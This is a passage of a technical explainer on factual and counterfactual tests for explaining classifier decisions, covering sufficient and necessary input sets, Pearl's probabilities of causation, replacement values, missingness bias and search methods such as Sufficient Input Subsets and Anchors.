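# Factual and Counterfactual Reasoning in Explaining Classifier Decisions

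## The two questions and the terms they need

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into classes. A bank might use one to decide which loan applications to approve, and a chemist might use one to sort molecules by whether they are likely to cause mutations. In most modern classifiers, a training procedure rather than a programmer sets the sorting rule. It adjusts many internal parameters until the program's outputs match a set of labelled examples, and the parameters then stay fixed. The trained classifier is a function that takes a description of a case and returns a class, which is the classifier's decision.

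From here on, an input is one part of the description that an analyst can keep, remove or alter, such as the value in one field of a loan form, a region of pixels in a photograph, a word in a sentence or a link in a graph. Nobody can understand a function with thousands of inputs and millions of parameters just by reading it, and even the people who built it often cannot tell which inputs produced a particular decision. Explainable AI tries to find out. Many of its methods are experiments that change some inputs, run the classifier again and compare the decisions.

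Factual and counterfactual reasoning are two such experiments. In the factual test, an analyst removes all inputs except a chosen set and checks whether the decision stays the same. In the counterfactual test, the analyst removes only the chosen set and checks whether the decision changes. A set that passes the factual test is a sufficient set, and one that passes the counterfactual test is a necessary set. A small set that passes both is a decisive set.

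### The tests as formulas

Let $f$ be the classifier and $v$ the case under study, with decision $c = f(v)$. Choose a set $S$ of inputs and write $\bar S$ for all the rest. To remove an input is to put a replacement value in its place, such as zero or a blur; write $r$ for these values. The two tests are then

$$\text{factual: } f(v_S,\, r_{\bar S}) = c \qquad\qquad \text{counterfactual: } f(r_S,\, v_{\bar S}) \neq c$$

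*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2022) defines the same pair of tests for graph neural networks, which classify cases made of nodes and links, such as molecules. A mask $M$ marks the chosen links. Here it is a table of ones and zeros with the same shape as $A$, the table of all links. The factual test runs the classifier on the links that the mask keeps, $A \odot M$, where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The counterfactual test runs it on the remaining links, $A - A \odot M$.

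The factual test on $S$ and the counterfactual test on $\bar S$ run the classifier on the same altered case but require opposite results. $S$ therefore passes the factual test exactly when the leftover inputs, $\bar S$, fail the counterfactual test. $S$ passes both tests when it is enough for the decision and $\bar S$ is not.

These sets also have other names. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) lists "abductive explanations" and "sufficient reasons" for one kind, "contrastive explanations" and "necessary reasons" for the other, and, in work on images, the smallest sufficient region and the smallest destroying region. Some of these names have a stricter definition that doesn't use a fixed replacement value. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) count a set as sufficient only if no values of the other inputs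 could change the decision, and as contrastive if at least one choice of new values for its members would change it.

Their example has three inputs, each 0 or 1, and a classifier that returns 1 when "($x_1$ and $x_2$) or $x_3$" holds. The case (1, 0, 0) gets a 0. As long as $x_2$ and $x_3$ stay at 0, the decision cannot change, so these two inputs together are sufficient, and no smaller set is. Setting either of them to 1 changes the decision, so each is a contrastive set by itself. In general, every sufficient set must share at least one member with every contrastive set, since otherwise one could flip the decision by changing the contrastive set while leaving the sufficient set alone. The result of the counterfactual test depends on the replacement value. If the replacement is always zero, no set passes the test in this case, because two of the inputs are already zero and the blank case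 (0, 0, 0) also gets a 0.

### Three small rules

Suppose a classifier has two inputs, a and b, both present in the case under study. Removing an input means making it absent. The classifier returns "yes" in this case whether its rule is "a or b" or "a and b".

| Chosen set | "a or b", factual | "a or b", counterfactual | "a and b", factual | "a and b", counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | passes | fails | fails | passes |
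| b | passes | fails | fails | passes |
| a with b | passes | passes | passes | passes |

Under the rule "a or b", each input is enough for a yes, so removing only one changes nothing. An analyst who applied only the counterfactual test, one input at a time, would conclude that neither input mattered. Under "a and b", removing either input turns the yes into a no, but neither is enough alone. An analyst who applied only the factual test, one input at a time, would then reach the same conclusion. That conclusion is wrong for both rules, because the answer is no when a and b are both removed.

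Mothilal and Tan (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, give a slightly more complex rule that mixes the two. The classifier returns yes when $0.4x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.1x_3$ is at least 0.5, and all three inputs equal 1, for a total of 0.6. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the total to 0.2 and flips the decision, so they call $x_1$ a but-for cause, meaning that the decision would have been different but for its value. Setting $x_2$ to zero leaves exactly 0.5, so the decision is still yes. No single input is enough for the decision. The pair $x_1$ and $x_2$ passes both tests, because together they reach 0.5, and setting both to zero leaves only 0.1. The pair $x_1$ and $x_3$ passes for the same reason. A case can therefore have more than one decisive set, and the tests give no way to choose between them.

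In all three rules, as in nearly every case, the full set of inputs also passes both tests. It always passes the factual test because keeping everything changes nothing. It usually passes the counterfactual test because removing everything leaves a blank case, which usually gets a different decision. If the blank case gets the same decision, the full set fails the counterfactual test and the empty set passes the factual one, which means the classifier needed no evidence to decide as it did. But an explanation that lists every input explains nothing. Tan and colleagues make this point about graphs, where the whole graph is always a valid but worthless answer to the factual question. A useful answer must therefore also be small. Some authors require only that no member of the set is superfluous, which rules out the full set of three in the last example. Others want the fewest inputs possible,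 which is harder to find because a set with no superfluous member can still be larger than another set that passes.

A set of inputs is necessary, as the term is used here, if removing all of them together changes the decision. In ordinary speech, a condition is necessary if the outcome never occurs without it. Under the rule "a or b", the pair is a necessary set because removing both turns the yes into a no, but neither a nor b is necessary in the ordinary sense. Adding inputs to a necessary set can make it no longer necessary, because some inputs may count against the decision, and removing them along with the rest can restore the original decision.

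### From Mill to Lewis

Both tests date back at least to John Stuart Mill's *A System of Logic* (1843), which gave rules for finding the causes of a phenomenon by comparing cases. The method of agreement is to collect cases of the phenomenon that have only one other circumstance in common, and to take that circumstance to be the cause or the effect. The method of difference is to find a case with the phenomenon and a case without it that are alike in every other circumstance but one.

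The counterfactual test is Mill's method of difference with a constructed second case, such as the same loan application without the chosen fields. The factual test is closer to his method of agreement, since the altered case shares only the chosen inputs with the original, and the analyst checks whether it also gets the same decision. Mill had to find comparison cases in the world, whereas an analyst with a classifier can construct as many as the computer can run. The method of agreement is still weak where cases get the same decision with no circumstance in common. Under the rule "a or b", for example, a case with only a and a case with only b both get a yes.

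The "would have" form of the idea goes back to David Hume. In 1748 he defined a cause as an object regularly followed by another, then added, as if restating the definition, "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". In *Causation* (1973), the philosopher David Lewis argued that the added words were a separate theory, which he thought more promising. On that theory, a cause is something that makes a difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), when two events have both happened, the second causally depends on the first if the second would not have occurred without the first. Lewis determined whether such a sentence is true by comparing how closely possible worlds resemble the actual one. The sentence is true if some world with neither event is closer to the actual world than any world with the second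 event but not the first.

This applies easily to classifiers. Ignatiev and colleagues, building on earlier work in modal logic, treat possible cases as the worlds and measure the distance between two cases by the number of inputs on which they differ. In their example, the closest worlds to (1, 0, 0) with a different decision are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), which each differ from it on one input.

Lewis held that dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary. In a standard example, one assassin shoots while a second stands ready to fire if the first does not. The victim's death does not depend on the first assassin's decision to shoot, yet that decision caused it. Overdetermination, in which several separate sets of inputs are each enough for the decision, creates a similar difficulty for classifiers, and the smallest example is "a or b".

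### Pearl's three probabilities

Lewis's definition covers only the "without it" half of causation. In *Probabilities of causation* (1999), the computer scientist Judea Pearl formally defined both halves and argued that a good explanation needs both. Oxygen is necessary for a house fire, but nobody would accept it as the explanation, because oxygen is nearly always present and fires are rare. A shot from a kilometre away hardly ever hits, so the general tendency of such shots to kill explains very little. But if a particular shot did hit, that should weigh heavily in deciding whether the shooter is to blame.

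Write $x$ for the presence of the cause and $x'$ for its absence, and $y$ and $y'$ likewise for the effect. A subscript marks an intervention: $y_x$ means that the effect would occur if someone set the cause to present, and $y'_{x'}$ means that it would fail to occur if someone set the cause to absent. Pearl's definitions are

$$PN = P(y'_{x'} \mid x, y) \qquad PS = P(y_x \mid x', y') \qquad PNS = P(y_x,\, y'_{x'})$$

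PN, the probability of necessity, conditions on cases in which cause and effect both occurred. It is the chance that the effect would have been absent without the cause. PS, the probability of sufficiency, conditions on cases in which neither occurred, and is the chance that introducing the cause would have produced the effect. PNS, the probability of necessity and sufficiency, conditions on nothing. It is the chance that a case drawn from the whole population would respond both ways, with the effect if the cause is present and without it if the cause is absent. One equation ties the three together:

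$$PNS = P(x, y)\,PN + P(x', y')\,PS$$

Pearl illustrates them with figures on leukemia deaths among children in southern Utah, downwind of nuclear tests in Nevada. Of the children with high exposure to fallout, 30 died of leukemia and 69,130 survived. Of those with low exposure, 16 died and 59,010 survived. To calculate the three probabilities from these counts, Pearl has to assume that exposure was unrelated to the children's other risks and that radiation never protected anyone from the disease. Under those assumptions, PNS is the difference between the two death rates, about 1.6 in ten thousand. Dividing that difference by the death rate in the high-exposure group gives a PN of about 37.5 percent. Dividing it by the survival rate in the low-exposure group gives a PS that is also about 1.6 in ten thousand.

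A PN of 37.5 percent means that about 11 of the 30 exposed children who died would have lived without the exposure. The PS means that about 10 of the 59,010 less exposed survivors would have died with it. Adding these groups gives about 21 children out of 128,186 who would die if exposed and live if not, and that proportion is the PNS. Radiation was a fairly likely necessary cause of any given death among the exposed, but a very weak sufficient cause, since nearly all exposed children survived.

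Ordinary conditional probabilities do not measure the chance that a child who died would have lived with less exposure. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) points out that in logic "x is necessary for y" can mean "if y, then x" or, equivalently, "if not x, then not y", but that the two are no longer equivalent as probabilities. They differ widely in the Utah figures, where 30 of the 46 leukemia deaths, or 65 percent, occurred among highly exposed children, while 99.97 percent of less exposed children did not die of leukemia.

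PN corresponds well to the counterfactual test. Both start from a case in which the chosen inputs are present and the decision has occurred, then remove those inputs. PS corresponds less well to the factual test, because PS starts from cases that lack both the cause and the effect and adds the cause, whereas the factual test starts from the original case and removes the other inputs. Mothilal and Tan use a measure of sufficiency that is closer to the factual test. They hold the chosen inputs fixed, vary the others over many settings, and record how often the decision stays the same. Some researchers use the names "PN" and "PS" without Pearl's definitions. Tan and colleagues, for example, use them for the shares of explanations that pass the counterfactual and factual tests, which are useful measures of a method's success rate.

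### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

In the Utah example, the counterfactual for a child who was exposed and died is the outcome without exposure, which nobody can observe. Statisticians usually use the word in this sense. In explainable AI it usually refers to an altered input, such as a loan application with a higher income that the bank's model would have approved. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) covers both uses by defining a counterfactual as an if-then statement whose "if" part is untrue or unrealized and whose "then" part describes the potential outcome. Researchers in causal inference, the study of cause and effect from data, fix the "if" in advance and try to estimate the "then". Those in explainable AI start from the "then", a different decision, and search for an "if" that produces it.

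Their example of the contrast comes from recruitment. In causal inference, one might study whether race affects the probability of getting a job interview. In explainable AI, one might tell a rejected applicant that the model would have predicted an invitation if the résumé had included Python and AI.

The two fields also face different obstacles. A patient cannot both take a drug and not take it, so researchers in causal inference have to estimate the missing outcome, usually by comparing averages between groups. With a classifier, one can run both the original case and an altered version and observe both decisions. But choosing the alteration is hard, because a case with many inputs can be altered in an enormous number of ways.

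The counterfactual test and the related counterfactual explanation both belong to the explainable-AI side of this divide. A counterfactual explanation is an altered version of the case, close to the original, that receives a different decision. Shmueli and colleagues trace it to work by Martens and Provost in 2014 on a model that flagged web pages as adult content. The explanation there was a list of words whose removal from the page would have changed its class. Wachter and colleagues extended the idea in 2017 to tables of data, where one changes a value instead of deleting it.

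### Causes in the model and causes in the world

Both tests yield causal claims only about the model. If removing a word changes the decision, the word affected the model's output, but this does not show that the thing the word stands for affects anything outside the model. For example, if a model rejects loan applicants because of their postcode, changing the postcode on the form might well turn a rejection into an approval, but that would not mean that moving house makes an applicant more likely to repay.

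Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, separates knowledge of what caused the model's output from three other things that people also call causal understanding. These are knowledge of the physical system the model represents, of how the real features affect one another (as income and postcode do in society), and of what a person can control. Baron argues that counterfactual explanations give true causal information about the model, but do not reliably give all of it. Under a rule like "a and b", an explanation that names only a identifies a real cause but omits another.

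Shmueli and colleagues seem to disagree with Baron, since they classify counterfactual explanations under correlation and reserve causation for causal inference. They disagree mostly because they are describing different links. Shmueli and colleagues mean the link between inputs and real outcomes, which the model learned from correlations in its training data and which may be spurious. Baron means the link between inputs and the model's output, where the analyst can intervene directly. Baron's usage suits the tests described here, as long as the two links are not confused.

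A single result supports only a limited claim, even about the model itself. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims about models by a ladder that Pearl devised. The lowest rung covers correlations, the second covers the effects of interventions, and the third covers what would have happened in one particular case. Evidence from a lower rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. An analyst who alters a case and reruns a deterministic classifier gets a third-rung answer directly, but only for that case and that alteration, because a word that changes the decision in one sentence might make no difference in another.

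The simplest versions of the tests also assume that one can change each input while holding the others fixed. Mothilal and Tan state this assumption openly and leave the dependencies among real features to later work. The assumption is harmless for the model, which returns a decision for any combination of values. But real features often vary together, so the altered case may describe an impossible applicant, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of employment.

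## Choosing the inputs and what it means to remove them

Before running either test, an analyst must decide what counts as one input and what to replace a removed input with. Both choices can change the result. Removal usually requires a replacement value because a photograph must have a value at every pixel, and most classifiers of tables need a number in every column.

### The unit

For a table of data, the natural unit is the column. One classifier in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* predicts Californians' incomes from ten columns, such as age, education and occupation. Ten columns have only 1,024 possible subsets, few enough to test them all. Columns that jointly encode one fact should be treated as one unit. For example, if a program stores a person's region as several columns, with a 1 in the column for that region and a 0 in the others, changing just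 one of them can produce a person with no region or with two.

Images have far more candidates. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 of them, and a single pixel seldom matters because its neighbours carry nearly the same information, so analysts often group pixels. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) cut such photographs into 196 square patches. In other experiments they used superpixels (irregular patches of similar pixels) or removed entire people to see whether a model's labels for the other objects changed. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) searched over a grid of 56 by 56 cells stretched to the size of the photograph, and found that coarser grids removed many stray specks from the results. But coarse units lose detail. If a patch covers both a dog's ear and the sofa behind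 it, removing the patch doesn't show which of the two mattered.

In a graph, the unit can be a link, a node or one attribute of a node, such as the element of an atom. Tan and colleagues' tests, described above, use links. An undirected link has two entries in the adjacency matrix, and both must be removed together.

### The replacement value

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) compares 26 explanation methods that work by removing inputs. Under its definition of full removal, the output may depend only on the inputs that remain. Setting the other inputs to zero meets this condition, but blurring them does not, because a blurred region still depends on the original pixels, and something as large as a mountain can still be visible. LIME, a popular method, scores inputs by switching off random groups of them. Its version for tables fails the condition because it replaces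 a category with a different one drawn at random, so the replacement still depends on the original category.

These are the main options, in the notation of the two tests:

| What replaces the removed inputs | Output when only $S$ remains |
|---|---|
| Zero | $f(v_S,\, 0)$ |
| A fixed default, such as grey or the column's mean | $f(v_S,\, r_{\bar S})$ |
| A sample from a generative model, which fills the gap to fit what remains | $f(v_S,\, \tilde x_{\bar S})$ with $\tilde x_{\bar S} \sim p_G(\cdot \mid v_S)$ |
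| Values from the data, whatever the kept inputs are | $\mathbb{E}[f(v_S,\, X_{\bar S})]$ |
| Values from cases in the data that match the kept inputs | $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = v_S]$ |

The last two rows are averages over many altered cases. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* covers all such choices with one formula, the average restricted prediction:

$$f_S(v) = \mathbb{E}_{X_{\bar S} \sim \mathcal{V}}\,[\,f(v_S,\, X_{\bar S})\,]$$

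Here $f$ returns a score, such as the probability of a class, instead of the class. The analyst fixes the kept inputs, draws the rest from a reference distribution $\mathcal{V}$, and averages the scores. A fixed default is the special case in which every draw is the same. The decision based on the average can differ from the most common decision among the draws. With a cut-off of 0.5, three draws that score 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10 give two "yes" decisions and one "no", but their average of 0.40 gives a "no".

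The reference also determines the score of the blank case. In one experiment in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations*, a classifier looks for bleeding in brain scans, and the replacement is the average of all training scans. The classifier gives that average scan a score of about 0.64, which counts as "bleeding" at a cut-off of 0.5, so even the full set of inputs would fail the counterfactual test. The paper avoids this by counting a set as necessary if removing it brings the score close to that of the blank case.

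### One case, two verdicts

The effect of removing an input can depend heavily on the value that replaces it, as a small classifier in *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) shows. The classifier has three inputs and returns "yes" when $x_1 - x_2$ is greater than 1. In the case (1, 1, 1), the difference is 0, so the decision is "no".

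Suppose the analyst removes $x_2$ by replacing its value with 0. The difference becomes 1, which is still not greater than 1, so the decision stays "no" and $x_2$ fails the counterfactual test. If the analyst uses −1 instead, the difference becomes 2, the decision changes to "yes", and $x_2$ passes. On the scale some image classifiers use, from −1 for black to 1 for white, this is only the difference between painting a pixel grey and painting it black. The factual test on $x_1$ and $x_3$ runs the classifier on the same altered case, so the pair is sufficient if the replacement value is 0 but not if it is −1.

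Even when an analyst draws replacement values from real data, the result can depend on which cases the values come from. Suppose there are ten training cases, all with $x_3 = 1$, of which six have $x_2 = -1$ and four have $x_2 = 1$. If the analyst draws from all ten, ignoring the kept inputs, six in ten draws give a "yes", so the average is 0.6 and $x_2$ passes the counterfactual test. But suppose only four of the ten cases have $x_1 = 1$, like the case under study, and one of those four has $x_2 = -1$. If the analyst draws only from these four, the average is 0.25 and $x_2$ fails.

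Draws from matching cases show what the kept inputs imply. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* proves that if a classifier's score is the true expected label given all the inputs, then the average restricted prediction with this reference is the expected label given only the kept inputs. But such draws can give credit to inputs that the classifier never uses. Suppose a bank's classifier uses only income, and postcode predicts income perfectly. If the analyst keeps only the postcode, every draw has the applicant's original income, so the postcode passes the factual test. Draws that ignore the kept inputs avoid this flaw, but they produce more of the impossible applicants described earlier.

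### Cases unlike the training data

An altered case, such as a photograph with one half blacked out, is out-of-distribution if it is unlike anything in the training data. Training does not teach a classifier how to handle such a case, so its decision may have little to do with the evidence that remains.

The factual test usually produces examples less like the training data than the counterfactual test does. To test a small set of features, an analyst deletes almost everything else in the factual test but only the set itself in the counterfactual test. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, for example, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) keep 5 to 50 percent of a text to score sufficiency and 50 to 95 percent to score the effect of removal.

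Jain and colleagues measured how removal affects decisions on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with a thousand classes. They blacked out patches for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image and therefore needs a complete rectangle of pixels. As more patches went black, the network increasingly chose a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. With a quarter of the image black, its decisions were largely unrelated to the original subject. The decisions also changed quickly when the researchers blacked out the least conspicuous patches first, so lost evidence is probably not the main cause. Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias. Filling the patches with other colours produced much the same bias, and blurring them produced somewhat less.

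Medical classifiers have the same problem. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a classifier that recognised a tumour in a brain scan but changed its prediction to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts of the image and left the tumour visible. They found that the bias depends strongly on the share of inputs removed, which is a particular problem for the factual test.

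This drift distorts the two tests in opposite directions. For a scan classified as "tumour", it makes the factual test too hard to pass and the counterfactual test too easy, since blacking out almost any large region can produce "healthy". For a scan classified as "healthy", almost any set of inputs will look sufficient and hardly any will look necessary.

Hase and colleagues accept that when a black square changes a model's decision, the replacement really did cause the change. They object that the result may reflect accidents of how the model came about, whereas people who read an explanation expect it to reflect what the model learned from data. They imagine a model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Removing the word leaves only a marker for a hidden word, which never occurred in that training, so the model's output for the marker depends largely on its designer's settings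 and on the random numbers training started from.

Besides straying from the training data, a search can exploit quirks of the classifier. When Chang and colleagues searched for small regions with each test, the counterfactual search produced more specks and stray patches, especially with grey as the replacement. They suspect that the counterfactual search is too easy, because there are many ways to change an image that raise the probability of one of the 999 other classes. Adversarial examples, which are tiny, deliberately chosen changes that fool a classifier, are possible for the same reason. It is much harder to find a meaningless pattern that preserves the original class. So although the factual test is riskier for checking a given set, the counterfactual test gives a search more opportunities to exploit the classifier's quirks.

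### Filling the gap with something plausible

One remedy is to replace the removed pixels with something more realistic. Chang and colleagues compared six replacements: the mean colour, a blur, random colours, the average of nearby kept pixels, and the output of two generative models that fill in missing parts of photographs. In one experiment they removed random pixels from 1,000 photographs, a change that should not hide the subject. The classifier gave the correct class a higher probability with the two generative models than with the other replacements.

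Chang and colleagues then used each replacement to search for important regions in 50,000 photographs. To check a region, they cropped the photograph to the smallest box around it, enlarged the crop and ran the classifier again. Smaller boxes and more confident correct decisions gave lower scores, which were better. The stronger generative model scored −0.02, compared with 0.77 for blur and 0.84 for the mean colour. They also compared the boxes with ones people had drawn around the objects. On this test the same model did worst of the six, with an error rate of 57 percent, compared with 47 percent for the average of nearby pixels. They do not consider this a failure, since a classifier may need only part of an object, or may use its surroundings, such as the net around a fish.

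Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, tested whether infilling removes the evidence. They removed the whole bird from 1,000 photographs, and infilling erased more of what a classifier needs to recognise the bird than blurring or greying out did. Even when they blurred an entire photograph, the probability of the correct class stayed above the 0.001 expected from guessing. With blur, therefore, a set of inputs can pass the factual test partly because the blurred inputs outside it still carry evidence, and it can fail the counterfactual test because blurring the set leaves some of its own evidence in place.

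Infilling can also bring back what the analyst removed. In *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations*, the region that passes the factual test for a smile classifier is the smile itself. When a generative model redrew that region to fit the rest of the face, the new faces smiled too, and the decision did not change. The smile therefore failed the counterfactual test, because the rest of the face was enough to imply it. Covering the mouth with a grey patch might well have changed the decision.

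Infilling can also be less reliable than other replacements. Hase and colleagues randomly removed 20, 50 or 80 percent of the words in texts and measured the accuracy of two language models. The best methods were the hidden-word marker and a setting that makes the model ignore the removed positions. Replacing the words with zeros gave accuracy up to 10.45 points lower than the marker. Filling the gaps with a generative model often left accuracy more than 10 points below the best method and took over ten times as long. The new words may bring in evidence of their own.

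### Preparing the classifier for missing inputs

Another remedy is to include altered cases in the training data. Covert and colleagues explain that a classifier can learn to treat a zero as a missing value if zeros appear in random places during training. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half of the patches blacked out at random, and its decisions then changed much less when patches were removed. Before retraining, removing the patches that LIME ranked highest had changed decisions about as often as removing random ones. Afterwards, removing LIME's patches changed decisions clearly more often. Training a network of this size took about 20 hours on four graphics processors. More seriously, the retrained network is a different classifier from the one whose decision needed explaining, and it may use different inputs.

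Hase and colleagues avoid this by adding altered copies of the texts to every training batch, each keeping only 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the words. This raised accuracy after random removal by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between replacement values. Accuracy on complete texts fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets. However, the method requires control over the classifier's training.

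Training a model on altered texts changed the results of both tests. For each text, Hase and colleagues tried many random sets of words and chose the best. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, removing the best set lowered an ordinary model's confidence by 55.8 points, but a model trained on altered texts lost only 31.6. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, an ordinary model lost no confidence when given only the best set, while a model trained on altered texts lost 15.4 points. The ordinary models looked easier to explain, partly because strange inputs can push their confidence towards 0 or 1.

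Some classifiers need no replacement value. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them as a set, so an analyst can leave some out. When Jain and colleagues did this to a vision transformer without retraining it, the model usually kept its decision or moved to a related class. They also ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight replacement colours, and the top-ranked patches overlapped between colours barely more than randomly chosen patches would. Leaving patches out makes the choice of colour irrelevant, but each patch is then either in or out. This rules out the many search methods that gradually adjust a mask, a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of each input to keep.

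The cheapest remedy leaves the classifier alone and corrects its output. For a classifier with $m$ classes and output scores $z$, Sridhar and colleagues compute corrected scores $Wz + b$. They choose the numbers in $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected scores for an altered case match the classifier's decision on the original as well as possible. There are only $m^2 + m$ numbers to fit, or six for two classes. To measure missingness bias, they compare each class's share of decisions before removal, $p_c$, with its share afterwards, $q_c$:

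$$D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_c q_c \log \frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

Across eight medical datasets, the correction often reduced this bias more than retraining did. It worked best with a separate correction for each share of removed inputs, which suits the two tests because they remove such different amounts. However, the bias measure can understate errors because wrong changes in opposite directions cancel out. The method also requires the classifier's scores, which some commercial models do not provide, and the test results then apply to the corrected classifier instead of the original.

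### Choices for tables, images and graphs

For tables, values drawn from the data are usually the best replacement because they are easy to obtain and each is realistic for its own column. An analyst can draw them without regard to the kept inputs to learn which columns the classifier uses, or draw them from matching cases to learn what the kept facts imply. When many columns remain, few or no cases match exactly, so the second method requires approximation. Zero makes sense where it means absence, as in a count of earlier loans. A classifier's built-in handling of missing values is not always safer. Sridhar and colleagues found that the handling built into XGBoost, a widely used classifier based on decision trees, seemed to worsen the bias on two of three medical tables.

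For images, regions are usually better units than pixels. With a vision transformer, leaving patches out is the best-supported way to remove them, as long as the search does not need a gradual mask. With a convolutional network, infilling is the best-supported method, although it is limited by the quality of the generative model. Repeating the test with plain grey is worthwhile, because if a region passes the counterfactual test with grey but not with infilling, the generative model may have restored it. For text, the hidden-word marker is a reasonable default.

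Outright deletion is easiest with graphs, because graph classifiers accept graphs of different sizes and a zero in the table of links means there is no link. Node attributes still need a replacement value. Deleting links also leaves their nodes behind. Many graph classifiers add up or average information from all nodes, so an isolated node can still affect the decision unless the analyst deletes it too. Deletion can also produce unrealistic inputs. For example, the few bonds left after a factual test on a molecule may form a fragment that does not appear in the training data.

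## The factual test: finding inputs that are enough for the decision

The factual test takes only one run of the classifier if the analyst has already chosen a set of inputs. Choosing the set is harder. Because the full set always passes, the analyst looks for the smallest one that does:

$$\min_S |S| \quad \text{such that} \quad f(v_S,\, r_{\bar S}) = c$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of inputs in the set. A case with $n$ inputs has $2^n$ possible sets, or about a quadrillion for fifty inputs.

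There is probably no fast method that always finds the smallest set. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) proved that the problem is NP-complete for neural networks, even with a fixed replacement value. A fast general solution would also solve thousands of other problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution. Returning all $n$ inputs gives a set at most $n$ times as large as the smallest, and the paper proves that guaranteeing anything much better is NP-hard. These results concern the worst case, and practical methods often do well, but each has a limitation, such as not guaranteeing the smallest set or not being able to handle many inputs.

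### Removing inputs one at a time

Sufficient Input Subsets, a procedure that Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) introduced in *What made you do this?*, uses a score such as the probability of the class. A set is sufficient if its score is at least a threshold $\tau$. The search has three steps:

1. Start with all the inputs. Try removing each one, then permanently remove the one whose absence leaves the highest score. Repeat until nothing is left, and record the order.
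2. Starting from the blank case, put inputs back in reverse order until the score reaches $\tau$. These inputs form a sufficient set.
3. Delete that set from the case and repeat the first two steps on what remains. Stop when the remaining inputs together score below $\tau$.

Suppose a spam filter looks for the words "prize", "bank", "transfer" and "lunch", and an email contains all four. The filter assigns a spam probability of 0.90 if "bank" and "transfer" are both present. If not, it assigns 0.80 if "prize" is present and 0.10 otherwise. The word "lunch" lowers the result by 0.05. The full email therefore scores 0.85. Let $\tau$ be 0.70.

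| Words present | Score | Score after removing each word | Word removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| prize, bank, transfer, lunch | 0.85 | prize 0.85, bank 0.75, transfer 0.75, lunch 0.90 | lunch |
| prize, bank, transfer | 0.90 | prize 0.90, bank 0.80, transfer 0.80 | prize |
| bank, transfer | 0.90 | bank 0.10, transfer 0.10 | bank (a tie) |
| transfer | 0.10 | transfer 0.10 | transfer |

Putting "transfer" back gives 0.10, and adding "bank" as well gives 0.90, so these two words are the first sufficient set. The other two words, "prize" and "lunch", together score 0.75, so the search runs again. It removes "lunch" first, then "prize". "Prize" alone scores 0.80. The remaining word, "lunch", scores 0.05, so the search stops.

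The smallest sufficient set is "prize", but the search found it second. The greedy rule discarded "prize" early because removing it had no effect while "bank" and "transfer" were both present.

Carter and colleagues proved that removing any single member of a set found this way takes the score below $\tau$. They also proved that removing all the sets found does the same, unless together they include every input. If $\tau$ is also the cut-off for the decision, the union of these sets therefore passes the counterfactual test.

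The score can recover after a fall, so the first step has to continue until no inputs are left. For one handwritten 9, stopping when the score first fell below 0.7 would have given a much larger set than the full search found. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) describes a stricter version of one-at-a-time removal, in which a verification program checks whether the kept inputs are enough for every allowed value of the others.

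One full pass takes $n(n+1)/2$ runs of the classifier, which is 10 for the email but about 1.26 billion for a photograph of 50,176 pixels. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, made the search practical for photographs by using the gradient, which estimates how much the score would change if each pixel were masked. One gradient calculation ranks all the pixels, and the search then removes many at once. The resulting sets are still sufficient but may be larger than those from a full pass.

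In one experiment, Carter, Mueller and colleagues applied the original search to 422 neural networks, each of which predicted whether a particular protein would bind to a stretch of 101 DNA letters. Biologists have catalogued the letter patterns these proteins prefer, so the researchers could check the results independently. The sufficient sets matched the known patterns significantly better than the inputs chosen by several other methods, including LIME. This supports the method if the networks had learned the biology, which the researchers inferred from the networks' accuracy.

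### Searching for a rule

To avoid relying on one replacement value, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, test each set against many random replacements. They call a set of conditions an anchor if the decision nearly always stays the same when those conditions hold. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", which a classifier rates as positive, the anchor is the presence of "not" and "bad". The precision of a rule $A$ is the share of altered cases satisfying it that get the original decision:

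$$\text{prec}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(z \mid A)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(z) = f(v)\}\big]$$

$D(z \mid A)$ is the distribution of altered cases that satisfy the rule. Coverage is the share of altered cases that satisfy the rule when they are drawn without that restriction. The aim is to find the rule with the highest coverage among those with a precision of at least $\tau$, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95.

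The search starts with an empty rule and tries adding each possible condition. It estimates the precision of each candidate by running the classifier on random altered cases, with more runs for candidates that are hard to tell apart. It then keeps the ten best, tries adding another condition to each, and so on. Of the rules that turn out precise enough, it returns the one with the highest coverage. Because the precision is an estimate, the guarantee is probabilistic:

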